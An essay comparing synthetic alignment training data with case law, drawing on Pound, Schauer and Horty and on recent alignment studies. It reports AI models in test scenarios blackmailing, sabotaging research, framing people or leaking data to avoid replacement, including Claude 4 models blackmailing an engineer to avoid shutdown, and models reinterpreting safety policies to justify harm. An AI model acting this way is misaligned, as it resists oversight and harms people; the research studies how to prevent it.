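# Courts and data generators: where the law-in-action analogy fails for synthetic alignment training data

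## What the analogy compares

Companies that build AI models write down how they want those models to behave. Such a document is a *specification*, though its developer may call it a constitution or a model spec, and it consists mostly of general statements in ordinary language. One way to train a model to follow the specification is to have a model write many texts that apply its rules to particular situations, then train another model on those texts, which together form a *synthetic alignment corpus*. Courts similarly apply a legislature's general statutes to particular cases, and some writers on AI have compared the two processes.

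Suppose a specification contains the rule "warn the user only when the risk is serious", and a model generates three examples from it. In the first, a user plans to clean a bathroom with bleach and an ammonia spray together, and the response warns that the mixture gives off a toxic gas. In the second, a user wants to sharpen a kitchen knife, and the response explains the angle and the strokes without mentioning the risk of cuts. In the third, a user who likes to eat raw cookie dough asks how long it keeps in the fridge, and the response gives the number of days and warns that raw flour and raw eggs can carry bacteria.

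Few people would dispute the bleach or knife examples. The cookie dough is harder to judge because most people who eat it come to no harm, but a few fall badly ill. The warning should be dropped if "serious" means likely, but kept if it means grave when it happens. The rule doesn't specify which meaning applies. The example supports the second, at least for dough, and a model that learns from a few hundred similar examples may come to treat small chances of grave harm as serious elsewhere too.

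The analogy compares the specification to a statute and the training examples to case law. A statute against causing serious injury gets much of its content from decisions about broken fingers and black eyes, so someone who has read the cases knows more than someone who has read only the statute. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) describes adjudication as a process in which courts apply a rule to one set of facts after another, and in doing so confront and resolve its ambiguities. The analogy therefore treats the specification as "law in the books" and the corpus as "law in action", a phrase lawyers have used since 1910.

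### Pound's contrast

The phrase "law in action" comes from the American legal scholar Roscoe Pound. His article "Law in Books and Law in Action" begins with Tom Sawyer, who insists on digging a tunnel with case-knives because prisoners in books always use knives. After hours of blistering work, Tom switches to a pickaxe but keeps calling it a knife. Pound thought that law has always worked this way: when a rule stops being practical, people keep the rule, do something else, and call the new practice by the old name. English courts had a remedy against a person who found lost goods and kept them. They extended it to other kinds of misappropriation by pretending that the owner had lost the goods. Pound cites a nineteenth-century American report in which the plaintiff is said to have carelessly mislaid a hundred wagonloads of merchandise, which the defendant then found.

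*Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique* (2016), Decoux's French version of Pound's paper, argues that a careful observer of Pound's own time would still find a distance between the rules that purport to govern people's dealings and the rules that do govern them. Pound draws his evidence from several areas of law. Courts claimed to strike down a statute only when it clearly conflicted with the constitution, yet by Pound's figures they had struck down 377 in five years. New York's highest court upheld a limit on bakers' working hours that the US Supreme Court then rejected, while on working hours in public contracts the Supreme Court upheld a limit and the New York court rejected one. The law in textbooks protected suspects from interrogation before trial, but the police interrogated them anyway, sometimes brutally, unless they could pay for a lawyer. Juries found for injured workers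 despite the doctrine the judge had just read to them. Couples who wanted a divorce settled the property between themselves and agreed on a tale of cruelty, although the law forbade collusion. Pound blamed mostly lawyers' habits of thought, and to a lesser extent rigid legislation and slow, expensive administration.

The legal historian Jean-Louis Halpérin has objected that Pound conflated two gaps. One is between what a statute or constitution provides and what courts decide. The other is between legal doctrine, the account of the law found in textbooks, and the observable behavior of people and officials. Pound's examples support this criticism. The dispute over bakers' hours concerns the first gap, since it is about courts and constitutional text. The colluding couple illustrates the second, since the judge may have faithfully applied the rule on cruelty to false evidence. The juries are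 hard to place because a verdict is both a court's decision and an expression of popular feeling. Decoux, who translated the article, preferred *pratique* to the more obvious *action* because Pound refers mostly to courts but chose examples that reach beyond them.

Pound's article contributed to American legal realism, a movement that got its name around 1930 and explained law by what courts do and why they do it. The realists drew on Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who argued in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that a client needs a lawyer to predict what the courts will do. Karl Llewellyn, a leading realist, distinguished paper rules, which statutes and treatises state, from real rules, which describe what courts regularly do. "Warn the user only when the risk is serious" is a paper rule, and a realist would look for the regularity behind it. For an AI model, a realist could look at the training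 examples or at the answers the finished model gives to actual people. These can differ because of how a developer makes a corpus and what training does with it.

### From a rule to a corpus

Practice varies between developers, and Kolt, Caputo and colleagues complain in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) that key decisions in these pipelines are often opaque. They describe developers using combined feedback from people and AI models to evaluate a system's outputs against a predetermined list of specifications, then refining the system until its outputs better match the specifications. Where a model writes the training texts, a plausible pipeline has six stages.

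People at the company first write the specification, which states the rule and, if they are careful, includes a few lines on what they mean by it.

Next, the developer prompts the generator to invent messages from users whose plans involve some risk. The developer varies the activity (cooking or climbing, for example), how cautious the user is, and how often and how badly the hazard hurts people. These prompts determine which questions the rule is applied to. If none of them leads to cookie dough or a similar case, the corpus will contain no application of the rule to small chances of grave harm, and the trained model will have to extrapolate from examples about bleach and knives.

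The generator then drafts a response to each situation, often with the rule in its prompt. These drafts tend to have mistakes. For example, the one about the kitchen knife might end with four sentences on cuts, first aid and keeping children away. A further prompt therefore has a model criticise the draft against the rule, and the model then uses the criticism to rewrite the response. Here the critique would be that a nicked finger is not a serious risk, and the rewrite would omit the four sentences.

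After the rewrite, a model or a simpler program scores each example for agreement with the rule, and the developer discards those below a cut-off, usually along with near-duplicates. People may read a sample. When the rule is vague, this filter does more than control quality, because it has to apply some interpretation of the vague word. If the scoring prompt treats "serious" as "likely", the dough example scores badly and is discarded. That changes how the corpus treats rare harms, even though nobody decided to change it.

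The last stage is training. Models process text in fragments called tokens. Write *x* for the situation in an example and y₁, …, yₙ for the tokens of the response. A standard procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters θ so as to lower the quantity

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Training makes each token of the response more probable, given the situation and the tokens before it. The formula does not include the rule. Unless the developer includes the rule or the critique in the training text, the model receives only a situation and a response during training. How it responds to serious risks then has to come from what the examples have in common and what it learned before.

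A corpus may also contain *explanatory documents*, which don't show a response to anyone. The generator could write a memo on why constant warnings teach people to skip all warnings, or an imaginary interview in which the rule's drafter explains what she meant by "serious". Training on such a document makes that kind of discussion more probable, and any effect on answers to users is indirect. (A text that shows a situation and what the model does about it is still an example, even if the response gives its reasons.) The legal counterpart of an explanatory document is a treatise or a committee report. Pound classed textbooks as law in the books, so by his standard the phrase "law in action" doesn't describe the explanatory documents in a corpus.

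### Three layers and two gaps

With the pipeline in view, the analogy looks like this.

| In law | In the pipeline | In the case of the warning rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | The developer's staff who write the specification | The people who chose the word "serious" |
| Statute | Specification | "Warn the user only when the risk is serious" |
| Judge | Generator, with its prompts and filters | The model that drafts, criticises and rewrites the answer about dough |
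| Decision | Example | The question about dough, with its answer and its warning |
| Later court | Trained model | The finished model, when someone asks about raw oysters |
| Treatise or committee report | Explanatory document | The memo on why constant warnings fail |

The analogy first fails at the row for the decision. When a court holds that a broken finger is a serious injury, a defendant who might otherwise have gone home goes to prison. The holding affects that defendant whether or not later courts follow it. The example about dough affects no one when a generator writes it, because its user is fictional, nobody reads its warning, and the filter may discard it. Any effect comes later, when the example is used to train a model that will answer real people.

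The slogan has two layers, books and action, but the pipeline has three: the specification, the corpus, and the trained model's conduct. The *application gap* is the distance from specification to corpus, since the examples may apply the rule in ways that its authors would reject. The *training gap* is the distance from corpus to conduct, since the trained model may behave differently from the examples, especially in situations unlike them.

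Some invented numbers show why it pays to keep the gaps apart. Say that the authors of the rule would want a warning in 20 of every 100 conversations about rare but grave harms. The generator, which leans towards caution, puts one in 90. The trained model, once in use, warns in 60. Someone who compares the authors' intention with the model's conduct finds an excess of 40 points, which breaks down as follows:

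60 − 20 = (90 − 20) + (60 − 90)

The application gap is 70 points, and the training gap offsets 30 of them, so the corpus looks better than it is when judged by the model's conduct alone. With slightly different numbers, the two errors would cancel, and the developer would mistake a bad corpus and a model that learned it poorly for a success, until the next training run changed the errors so that they no longer cancelled.

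Halpérin's two gaps partly resemble those in synthetic alignment training. A court that departs from a statute is much like a generator that departs from a specification. His other gap, between doctrine and social fact, resembles the training gap between corpus and conduct in that both end with what happens among people. But the police officers in Pound's article had not learned to interrogate suspects from the textbooks they ignored, whereas a trained model's conduct comes partly from its corpus. The officers departed from the textbooks because these had too little influence on habits learned elsewhere. A model may depart from its corpus for a similar reason, but also because it learned something from the examples that nobody intended.

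Relative to the specification, the corpus has a fair claim to be called law in action, because it applies general words to particular facts. Relative to the model's conduct, it is another text, closer to a collection of specimen judgments for teaching new judges. A defender of the analogy can reply that court decisions also have both roles, since they end up in law reports that other judges read, and Pound himself expected the legal fictions of his day to pass into the books before long. That is true, but a judgment has a losing party before it has readers, and an example in a corpus never has one. In this respect the trained model's conduct is the better candidate for "action", and anyone who applies the term to the corpus should say that they mean action relative to the specification only.

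Kolt and colleagues note that some systems retrieve their specifications and deliberate over them in real time before answering. This complicates the scheme, because the wording of the rule then affects conduct directly rather than through the corpus. Such a model might follow the specification more closely by departing from its training examples, in which case a wide training gap would be desirable.

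### Who compares alignment with law

Caputo takes the analogy furthest, arguing that jurisprudence, the study of how judges should decide cases, and alignment, the effort to make AI models conform to human values, share one structure. Training data are to a model what precedent is to a court, a user's prompt is a new case, and the model's output is "a kind of holding". In another version of the essay, Caputo (2026) calls models "closely analogous to judges" and says they act like judges when they interpret language and choose among courses of action.

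Caputo's version differs from the table in two ways. His judge is the model in use, whereas the table treats the generator as the judge and the model in use as a later court. The precedents in his opening comparison are the massive general datasets on which developers first train a model, which consist mostly of texts written with no specification in mind. Alignment enters his account later, for cases where several continuations fit the data equally well or the most probable one would do harm, such as a recipe for anthrax. Something other than the pattern in the data must then decide, much as a judge turns to justice or policy when the precedents support more than one rule. A synthetic alignment corpus belongs on both sides of this division. It counts as precedent in his scheme because it is training data, but the developer made it to convey the values that were supposed to guide the decision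 when precedent was not enough.

Caputo handles precedent with some care. He borrows a definition from the English-law scholar Arthur Goodhart, in which a precedent is an earlier case that may serve as an example or as a rule for later ones. A generated example can plainly serve as an example to imitate, but it is much less clear whether it can serve as a rule. Caputo also confines himself to common-law countries, where a single decision can be binding. In a footnote, he mentions the civil-law doctrine of *jurisprudence constante*, under which authority emerges only after a long series of similar decisions, and says it might be interesting to explore for alignment. This doctrine may well suit a training corpus better than the common-law model does, since one example among many thousands usually has little effect on training.

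Kolt and colleagues, including Caputo, make a more modest claim. They treat law as a resource that alignment can use in three ways. Developers can adopt the content of legal rules, so that a model marketing a product avoids misrepresentations that would be fraud if a human seller made them. They can adapt methods of legal interpretation to situations that a specification does not foresee. They can also use legal concepts as a blueprint for problems of trust and cooperation. None of these uses requires a training pipeline to be a court system, and Kolt and colleagues stress one of the differences listed in the table. Legal rules in a democracy ideally come from public and accountable processes, while most alignment techniques train models on policies that a company wrote, often with little public input. They want alignment to draw on law for this reason, but they describe legal alignment as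 a "lower bound" that other approaches should supplement.

Work by He and colleagues, which Kolt and colleagues survey, comes closer to describing how a pipeline works. It compares alignment to legislation, adjudication and enforcement, and proposes reducing ambiguity in written principles by borrowing the canons courts use to interpret statutes. Klaassen and Schroeder, by contrast, argue that constitutional language misleads. The point about company-written policies gives their concern some support, because a reader who sees the word "constitution" is likely to assume that a public process produced the document.

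None of these positions amounts to the claim that a synthetic corpus stands to its specification as law in action stands to law in the books. Caputo's opening account of the two fields does without Pound's contrast, and so do the parallels from which Kolt and colleagues start. The claim is an extension of their comparisons, and if it fails, theirs may survive. Four objections to it start from things that courts have and generators seem to lack:

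1. Courts give reasons for their decisions, whereas a generated example can consist of a situation and a response with no reasons at all.
2. Courts decide disputes that opposing parties bring and that higher courts can review, whereas a generator invents its own cases and no one appeals.
3. Many judges with different outlooks produce the law in action, whereas a single model can write an entire corpus.
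4. A precedent binds later courts because of its source, whereas an example influences a trained model only through its statistical effect in training.

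## Decisions with and without stated reasons

Written out as an argument, the objection about reasons has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Courts give reasons for their decisions.
2. Those reasons fix a decision's reach, meaning the set of later cases that it settles.
3. The examples in a synthetic alignment corpus give no reasons.
4. Therefore nothing fixes the reach of an example.

The cookie dough example gives the argument some appeal. The response mentions the danger but doesn't explain why such a small chance of illness counts as serious. The generator may have warned the user because the illness could be severe, because the food was raw, or because the user didn't seem to know about the hazard. Any of these reasons would explain the warning about dough, but only severity would also call for warning a user who plans to walk home through a thunderstorm and plainly knows about lightning.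 A court that had ruled on the dough would probably have explained its reasoning in a written opinion that a later court could look up.

Courts often give no reasons for their decisions, though. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, an introduction to legal reasoning, points out that giving reasons is less common in law than people tend to claim. The US Supreme Court turns away thousands of cases a year without explaining why. A trial judge answers an objection with "sustained" or "overruled" because explaining every such ruling would stall the trial. Juries give no reasons at all. Twelve people would struggle to agree on them, and jury decisions, like secret ballots, are normally meant to be protected from outsiders examining the reasons behind them.

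The premise is more plausible if it covers only the decisions that later courts follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, most cases create no precedent, because the parties disagree only about what happened. A court creates a precedent when it resolves a dispute about the law. A common-law court then typically writes a judgment with five parts: the facts, the legal question, the reasoning, the ruling on that question, and the result for the parties. A bare training example has only the facts and the result.

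### What a reason adds to a result

Schauer observes that a reason is almost always more general than the result it supports. Someone who says she is carrying an umbrella because the forecast is for rain implies that she would carry one whenever rain is forecast. *Brown v. Board of Education* concerned schools in Topeka, Kansas, but the US Supreme Court's reason, that separate schools are inherently unequal, covered every segregated public school in the country. The reason for a reason is more general still. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* the Court struck down one state's ban on contraceptives because it objected to all such bans, and it objected to them because they restricted privacy. Lawyers could then rely on a right to privacy in cases that were not about contraceptives, including *Roe v. Wade*.

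Because reasons are general, a court that gives one commits itself, at least presumptively, to deciding later cases by it, including cases whose details it cannot yet foresee. Schauer compares this to making a promise, since other people rely on what the court has written. Courts sometimes fail to keep this commitment. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* the Supreme Court refused to let state courts enforce private agreements that kept people out of housing because of their race, on the ground that enforcement by a court turns private discrimination into action by the state. Taken literally, this reason would also have covered racist conditions in wills and the use of trespass law against sit-in demonstrators, but the Court was unwilling to go that far. When lawyers call a decision unprincipled, they usually mean that a court has done something like this. A court that foresees this problem may deliberately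 give a narrow reason, or none.

Lawyers call the binding part of a decision's reasoning its ratio, and they have long argued about how to find it. Arthur Goodhart, whose definition of precedent Caputo borrows, proposed in 1930 that the ratio consists of the material facts of the case together with its outcome. Schauer applies this test to *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company*, a New York decision of 1916. MacPherson was hurt when a wheel broke on his Buick. The court held Buick liable, even though he had bought the car from a dealer, had no contract with Buick, and the wheel was made by another firm. From those facts and that outcome, nobody can tell whether the decision is about Buicks, cars, wheels, consumer goods or dangerous machines. The answer affects whether the decision would support a claim like Mrs Donoghue's, in another famous case, over a decomposing snail in her ginger beer.

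Goodhart would have replied that only material facts count, and that the make of the car isn't material. Schauer answers that something has to make a fact material. If a statute or another case does so, that source constrains the later court, and *MacPherson* itself adds nothing. He thinks that what a case stands for is elusive at best unless we look at the court's own statement of it.

A model trained on bare examples has to work as Goodhart recommended, from facts and outcomes. It has to get the right level of generality from elsewhere, most likely from texts it learned earlier. By Schauer's logic, those texts may account for much of what the developer credits to the examples.

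Even a stated reason does not fully settle how a decision applies to later cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judgments very rarely identify their own ratio, and that when a court does formulate it, later courts need not treat the exact wording as binding. Later courts can also *distinguish* a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the facts differ, even though the new case falls within the earlier ratio. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away trust property, and a court orders the recipient to return it because she paid nothing for it. In a later case, the recipient has also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep it, even if a higher court made the first ruling. Its new rule must keep the factors in the old one and add to them, and must still produce the same result in the first case. Because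 later courts have this freedom, it is safer to claim that reasons narrow a decision's reach than that they fix it.

### A refusal with and without its reason

The philosopher John Horty has compared two formal models of precedent that make the contribution of a reason exact. Both describe a case as a set of factors, each of which favors one side. Suppose a user asks an AI model for a woman's home address. Two factors favor refusing:

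- r1: she is a private person
- r2: the user has said that he is angry with her

Two others favor helping:

- h1: her address is in a public register
- h2: he has a parcel of hers to return

The response is a refusal. Under the *result model*, this decision settles only later cases that are at least as strong for refusal, meaning those that contain both r1 and r2 and no factor for helping beyond h1 and h2. An angry user who has no parcel to return therefore gets a refusal. A calm user may get the address, because his case lacks r2 and so helping him doesn't contradict the earlier refusal.

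Under the *reason model*, the decision comes with a stated reason, which consists of some or all of the factors on the winning side. Suppose the response had included the sentence "I don't give out the addresses of private people", which mentions only r1. The decision then ranks r1 above h1 and h2 together, because r1 was enough to outweigh those two factors for helping. A later case must end in refusal if it contains every factor in the stated reason and no factors for helping other than h1 and h2. The calm user's case contains r1, h1 and h2. Helping him would rank h1 and h2 above r1, which contradicts the earlier decision, so he gets a refusal too.

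| New request | Factors | After a bare refusal | After a refusal because of r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry user, no parcel | r1, r2, h1 | must refuse | must refuse |
| Calm user with a parcel | r1, h1, h2 | may help | must refuse |
| Calm user with a parcel and an email in which the woman asks him to post it (h3) | r1, h1, h2, h3 | may help | may help |

Four factors can combine in 16 ways. The bare refusal settles four of them, and the refusal with r1 as its reason settles eight. If the response had given both the woman's privacy and the user's anger as its reason, R would have been r1 and r2, and the reason model would have matched the result model in every case. This illustrates Schauer's point about generality, that a reason covers more cases when it includes fewer factors.

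The row with the email is an example of distinguishing. The woman's request was not weighed in the first decision, so the model may help without implying that the first decision was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account of precedent with this structure, in which an earlier case is a decision on the balance of reasons that later courts must treat as correct. They may reach a different result because of a new consideration, but not because of a factor that was already outweighed in the earlier case.

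On this analysis, a bare example has a definite reach, the smallest that consistency allows, and the objection is right only that nothing extends it further. But a trained model doesn't work out what consistency requires. Training on the refusal to the angry user may lead it to refuse calm users too, or to refuse anything that involves an address, and Horty's result model doesn't predict which. Both of Horty's models also assume that someone has already chosen the factors. Choosing whether r1 should be "private person", "woman" or "someone the user knows" is the problem of the Buick again. Unlike the bare refusal, the response that talks about private people largely settles that choice.

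### The same examples with different reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on identical chat transcripts after giving each model a different explanation of them. In the transcripts, the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they value American things, or because they like cream cheese and have no principle behind it.

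The researchers wrote two specifications, one that explained the preferences by affordability and another by a liking for America. They produced a varied set of explanatory documents from each specification and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on each set. They call this stage midtraining because it comes after general pretraining and before training on examples. They then trained both copies on the same cheese transcripts.

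The two models differed on subjects unrelated to cheese. The model trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred the more affordable items in art, transport and fashion. The other endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese transcripts showed the values less strongly, so the transcripts added to the effect.

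The result resembles two courts reading *MacPherson* with different commentaries, one concluding that the case is about cars and the other that it is about consumer goods. The reasons were separate from the examples, as a committee report is separate from a statute, but they still changed what models learned from the examples. The objection is right that the cheese transcripts alone left open how broadly they applied, but a developer can settle much of that by stating reasons separately, without changing the examples.

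Cheese is a toy case, so Li and colleagues also ran a safety test. A model works as a company's email agent, learns from the messages that it may soon be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The training examples were much simpler, single-turn conversations. The specification behind them explained how fear of termination can undermine good judgment and why a model that knows little about its situation should distrust ends-justify-means reasoning. It also drew on Buddhist thought about impermanence to encourage equanimity about being replaced.

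The main comparison was with a baseline adapted from *deliberative alignment*, a method that Guan and colleagues published in 2024. Its examples include a chain of thought, in which the model reasons in writing before it responds. The baseline therefore included reasons too, but only inside the examples, with no explanatory documents.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
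| Examples with chain of thought (deliberative alignment baseline) | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The documents alone and the examples alone both fell far short of the combined result. The combination beat the baseline by 43 points on Qwen2.5 but by only 7 on Qwen3, so the gain depends heavily on the model. The combination beat the baseline on both models even when the examples that followed the documents had no chain of thought.

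The advantage also shrinks as the number of examples grows. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen3 needed about a tenth as much chain-of-thought data to reach a comparable misalignment rate. At the top of the range, however, the Qwen3 baseline caught up, and both methods' rates were too close to zero to compare on this test. A large enough collection of reasoned examples may therefore make separate documents unnecessary, at least for a problem of this difficulty. The scaling results come from one training run per setting, compared with four for the main comparison.

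Another experiment tested whether giving reasons works better than adding more rules. The researchers wrote three specifications around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added the values and motives behind each rule, and a third divided each rule into many sub-rules until it was as long as the version with explanations. All three supplied the same amount of training text. The explanations and the sub-rules both lowered the misalignment rate relative to the bare rules. This suggests that a rule can be extended to new situations by listing more cases, as in a statute, and not only by giving reasons.

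The explanations did reduce what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, the rate was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3, it was 6%, 2% and 0%. A plausible reason is that a bare rule can be read at several levels of generality, including some that suit a model with a stake in the outcome, and a stated purpose excludes most of those readings.

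### Examples that give their own reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied reasons included in the examples, mainly using Claude Sonnet 4, an older model from the AI company Anthropic. The model's misalignment rate averaged 22% across three invented test scenarios, in which it had opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

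First they trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios that closely resembled the test. A model had filtered these to keep only transcripts in which the assistant declined to do the harmful thing. The rate fell only to 15%, which suggests that training on correct outcomes was not enough.

The researchers then added a paragraph to the prompt used to generate the responses and removed it before training, so the training data included the responses it had influenced but not the paragraph itself. The best version described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents, opposes deception, argues openly against rules it finds unjust and leaves the final decision to humans. Responses written with this paragraph were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring the opportunity to misbehave. In one, the assistant observes that changing some performance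 data would be falsification, then decides to document the problem and object through proper channels. Training on such responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and roughly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. The reasons appeared in the responses themselves because the researchers had switched off the model's hidden thinking for all these datasets.

The most efficient dataset looked quite different. In it, a user faces a dilemma in which he could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around someone's oversight, and the assistant only advises him. Three million tokens of these dialogues did as well on the tests as about 85 million tokens of the lookalike scenarios. The model trained on them also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment, ahead of models trained on the lookalikes.

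This result fits Schauer's account better than any of the others. Advice and an autonomous agent's decision are different kinds of outcome, so a model can't generalize from one to the other by copying the outcome. But an advice dialogue consists largely of reasons, and a reason such as "you would be deceiving the people who are supposed to check your work" applies just as well to an agent with access to email.

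However, the comparison doesn't show that stating reasons caused the whole 12-point difference between 15% and 3%. The amount of data doesn't explain the gap, since the researchers got similar results when they repeated part of the comparison with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset. But the added paragraph could change any part of a response, including its tone and what the assistant chose to do instead of misbehaving. A cleaner experiment would delete only the sentences that give reasons from the better responses, then train another model on what remains.

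Evidence also suggests that reasons aren't the only factor. Kutasov and colleagues tried several prompts, including one that told the assistant to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Placing it before well-behaved responses during training reduced the misalignment rate further, although this adds no reasons to the responses. Much of the benefit of the advice dialogues also depended on having a model rewrite the responses.

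The researchers also found some support for explanatory documents. In another experiment, training on a large set of documents about Anthropic's constitution, mixed with fictional stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They used stories partly because a narrator can describe a character's reasons as well as actions. They are unsure what the stories need to contain to have this effect.

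All these results come from a company testing its own models, mostly with its own tests, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may not get the same effects. The midtraining study is easier to check because it used open models and its code is public. Kutasov was one of its advisers, though, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Neither study shows exactly how much reasons contribute, but we don't need to know that to reject the premise that synthetic examples give no reasons. A generator will write reasons if the developer asks for them, and the developer can put them in the response, in a chain of thought or in a separate document. Some corpora contain only situations and responses because somebody chose to leave the reasons out, perhaps to save tokens. Appellate judges have less choice, since convention generally requires them to explain their decisions.

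### Who has to stand by a reason

A developer can't commit a data generator to the reasons it gives by changing a prompt. When a court gives a reason, a lawyer in a later case can quote it back to the same court, and the opposing lawyer has to explain it away. Schauer notes that in practice lawyers can do this even with remarks that went beyond what the decision required, which in theory bind nobody.

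Suppose that in one training example the assistant refuses to reveal a woman's address, saying "I don't give out the addresses of private people", and in another it reveals one on the same facts. In the simplest pipeline, the generator writes each example without access to the others, so it can't detect the conflict. Nobody has relied on the refusal or is in a position to complain about the exception. Training on both examples raises the probability of each response, so the trained model may refuse some of the time.

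The developer could improve consistency by having a program search the corpus for examples that state the same reason and a model flag those that reach the opposite decision. The resulting corpus might well be more consistent than most case law. But the commitment to consistency would be the developer's, and the developer could drop the check before the next training run without explaining the change to anyone.

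If having to give reasons already constrained a generator's decisions, it might still not need an outsider to hold it to those reasons. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) investigated a similar question in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* They point out that many pressures on human judges, such as hopes of promotion and concern for reputation, don't affect an AI model. The obligation to justify a decision in terms of established legal doctrine might.

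The study used 13 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of assembly. Seven models received a summary of the facts, predicted whether the court had found a violation, and wrote a justification. One of the models was run at two levels of reasoning effort in place of two separate systems.

Given only the facts, the models reached the same decision as the court 73% of the time. When the prompt also laid out the four stages of the court's analysis and told the model to justify its decision in those terms, accuracy rose by two points, well within the margin of error, and the average quality score for the written answers stayed at 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. Results clearly improved when a retrieval system also supplied material from the court's guide to its case law. The simplest version raised accuracy by 7 points. The most elaborate version, in which another model first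 organized the material into an outline of the decisive questions, raised accuracy by 23 points and the quality score to 0.78.

Engel and colleagues conclude that all their interventions matter and that doctrine has a strong guiding effect. Their results support this for supplying the doctrine, but not for merely instructing the models to reason from it. Even the finding about supplied doctrine is fragile, because it rests on only thirteen cases and the guide, which dates from 2025, may discuss some of the decisions that the models had to predict. The averages also hide some odd results. With the simplest form of retrieval, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort dropped from 85% to 54%. A good justification was not a reliable sign of a correct conclusion either, since the composite quality score separated right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance.

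Predicting a court's decisions differs from writing a corpus, but if the pattern carries over, a prompt that only tells a generator to justify its responses by the specification will constrain it very little. The prompt would also need to include the relevant passages and preferably earlier examples that apply them.

Training a model on a reason doesn't commit the model to it either. After Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and the gap persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A judge may likewise know her court's reasons and privately reject them. She may not even have decided her own cases for the reasons in her opinions, as the realists suspected of judges in general. But once the court has published a reason, later lawyers can cite it to her,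 and she has to follow it, distinguish it or explain why the court was wrong.

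## Disputes, opponents and appeals

When people say that courts face "adversarial challenge" and data generators don't, the phrase covers several different things. People often have in mind something like a lawyer quoting a judge's earlier reasons back to her on behalf of a client who stands to gain. Suppose a tenant falls on a broken stair and sues her landlord. The fall really happened, and each side's lawyer tries to show that the other side is wrong. If the tenant loses, she can appeal to a higher court. Once the court publishes its judgment, people with no connection to the case can write articles arguing that the judge misunderstood the law.

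Many court decisions lack one of these features, for example because the landlord does not turn up or the tenant cannot afford an appeal. A training example typically lacks all four, because its user is fictional, nobody argues for the other side, nobody can appeal, and the developer does not publish the corpus. How much this matters depends on what each feature contributes in law and whether a pipeline can provide the same benefit another way.

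### Which situations get decided

Oliver Wendell Holmes praised the common law because its judges decide the case first and work out the principle afterwards. The US Constitution similarly limits federal courts to actual "cases" and "controversies". The usual defense of this approach is that a judge deciding a real dispute can see how a rule affects people, while someone making rules in the abstract has to guess.

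The disputes that reach a judge are an odd selection, though. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, asked which ones go to trial and which settle. Suppose a pedestrian claims $100,000 from a driver, and a trial would cost each of them $15,000. If both think she has a 95% chance of winning, she expects to come away from a trial with $80,000, and he expects to lose $110,000. Any settlement between those figures leaves both better off. But if she puts her chance at 70% and he puts it at 30%, she expects $55,000 and he expects to lose only $45,000, so no settlement suits both. Let p be her estimate, q his estimate, J the sum at stake and C the two sides' combined costs. They go to trial only if

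p − q > C / J

Here, their estimates have to differ by more than 30 points.

The two sides' estimates of who would win differ enough to prevent a settlement mainly in close cases. If the driver was doing 90 in a 30 zone, either side could be wrong about his speed by 10 miles an hour and still know who would win. If he was doing 33 in light rain, a small disagreement about the rain could change one side's estimate a lot. So disputes with an obvious outcome tend to settle, and the cases that judges decide tend to be those with uncertain outcomes.

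Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025) reports that nearly all models of litigation and a large body of evidence support the basic insight that litigated disputes aren't a random sample. Siegelman and Donohue's *The Selection of Employment Discrimination Disputes for Litigation* (1995) found that discrimination suits filed during recessions were more likely to settle and less likely to succeed, which fits the prediction that weak cases settle. However, Klerman and Lee report that most other models don't support Priest and Klein's more famous prediction, that plaintiffs will win about half of trials under certain conditions.

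If users could sue over warnings, disputes over the bleach and the kitchen knife would rarely reach court, but one over the cookie dough might. Someone who learned the warning rule only from law reports would read a lot about dough and oysters and perhaps nothing about knives. Human judges can cope because they learned the easy cases outside the courtroom. A developer can include the easy cases in the corpus by asking for them.

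Kutasov and colleagues describe one way to do this. They give a model Anthropic's constitution and a summary of the behavior that worries them, and ask it to list the relevant principles. The model then proposes several types of prompt for each principle and writes a scenario for each type. Their pipeline for explanatory documents branches similarly, from about a hundred document types to several thousand subtypes. The legal scholar Rachlinski describes adjudication as building law from the ground up, one dispute at a time, and legislation as building it from the top down. By that standard, this way of choosing cases is closer to legislation.

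Top-down selection can miss a whole kind of situation if nobody thinks of it. This seems to have happened with Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Most of the data meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat, with no examples of agentic tool use, where a model acts through software, such as by sending emails. That had been enough when people mostly used the models to chat. But when researchers gave Claude 4 models goals and tools in fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

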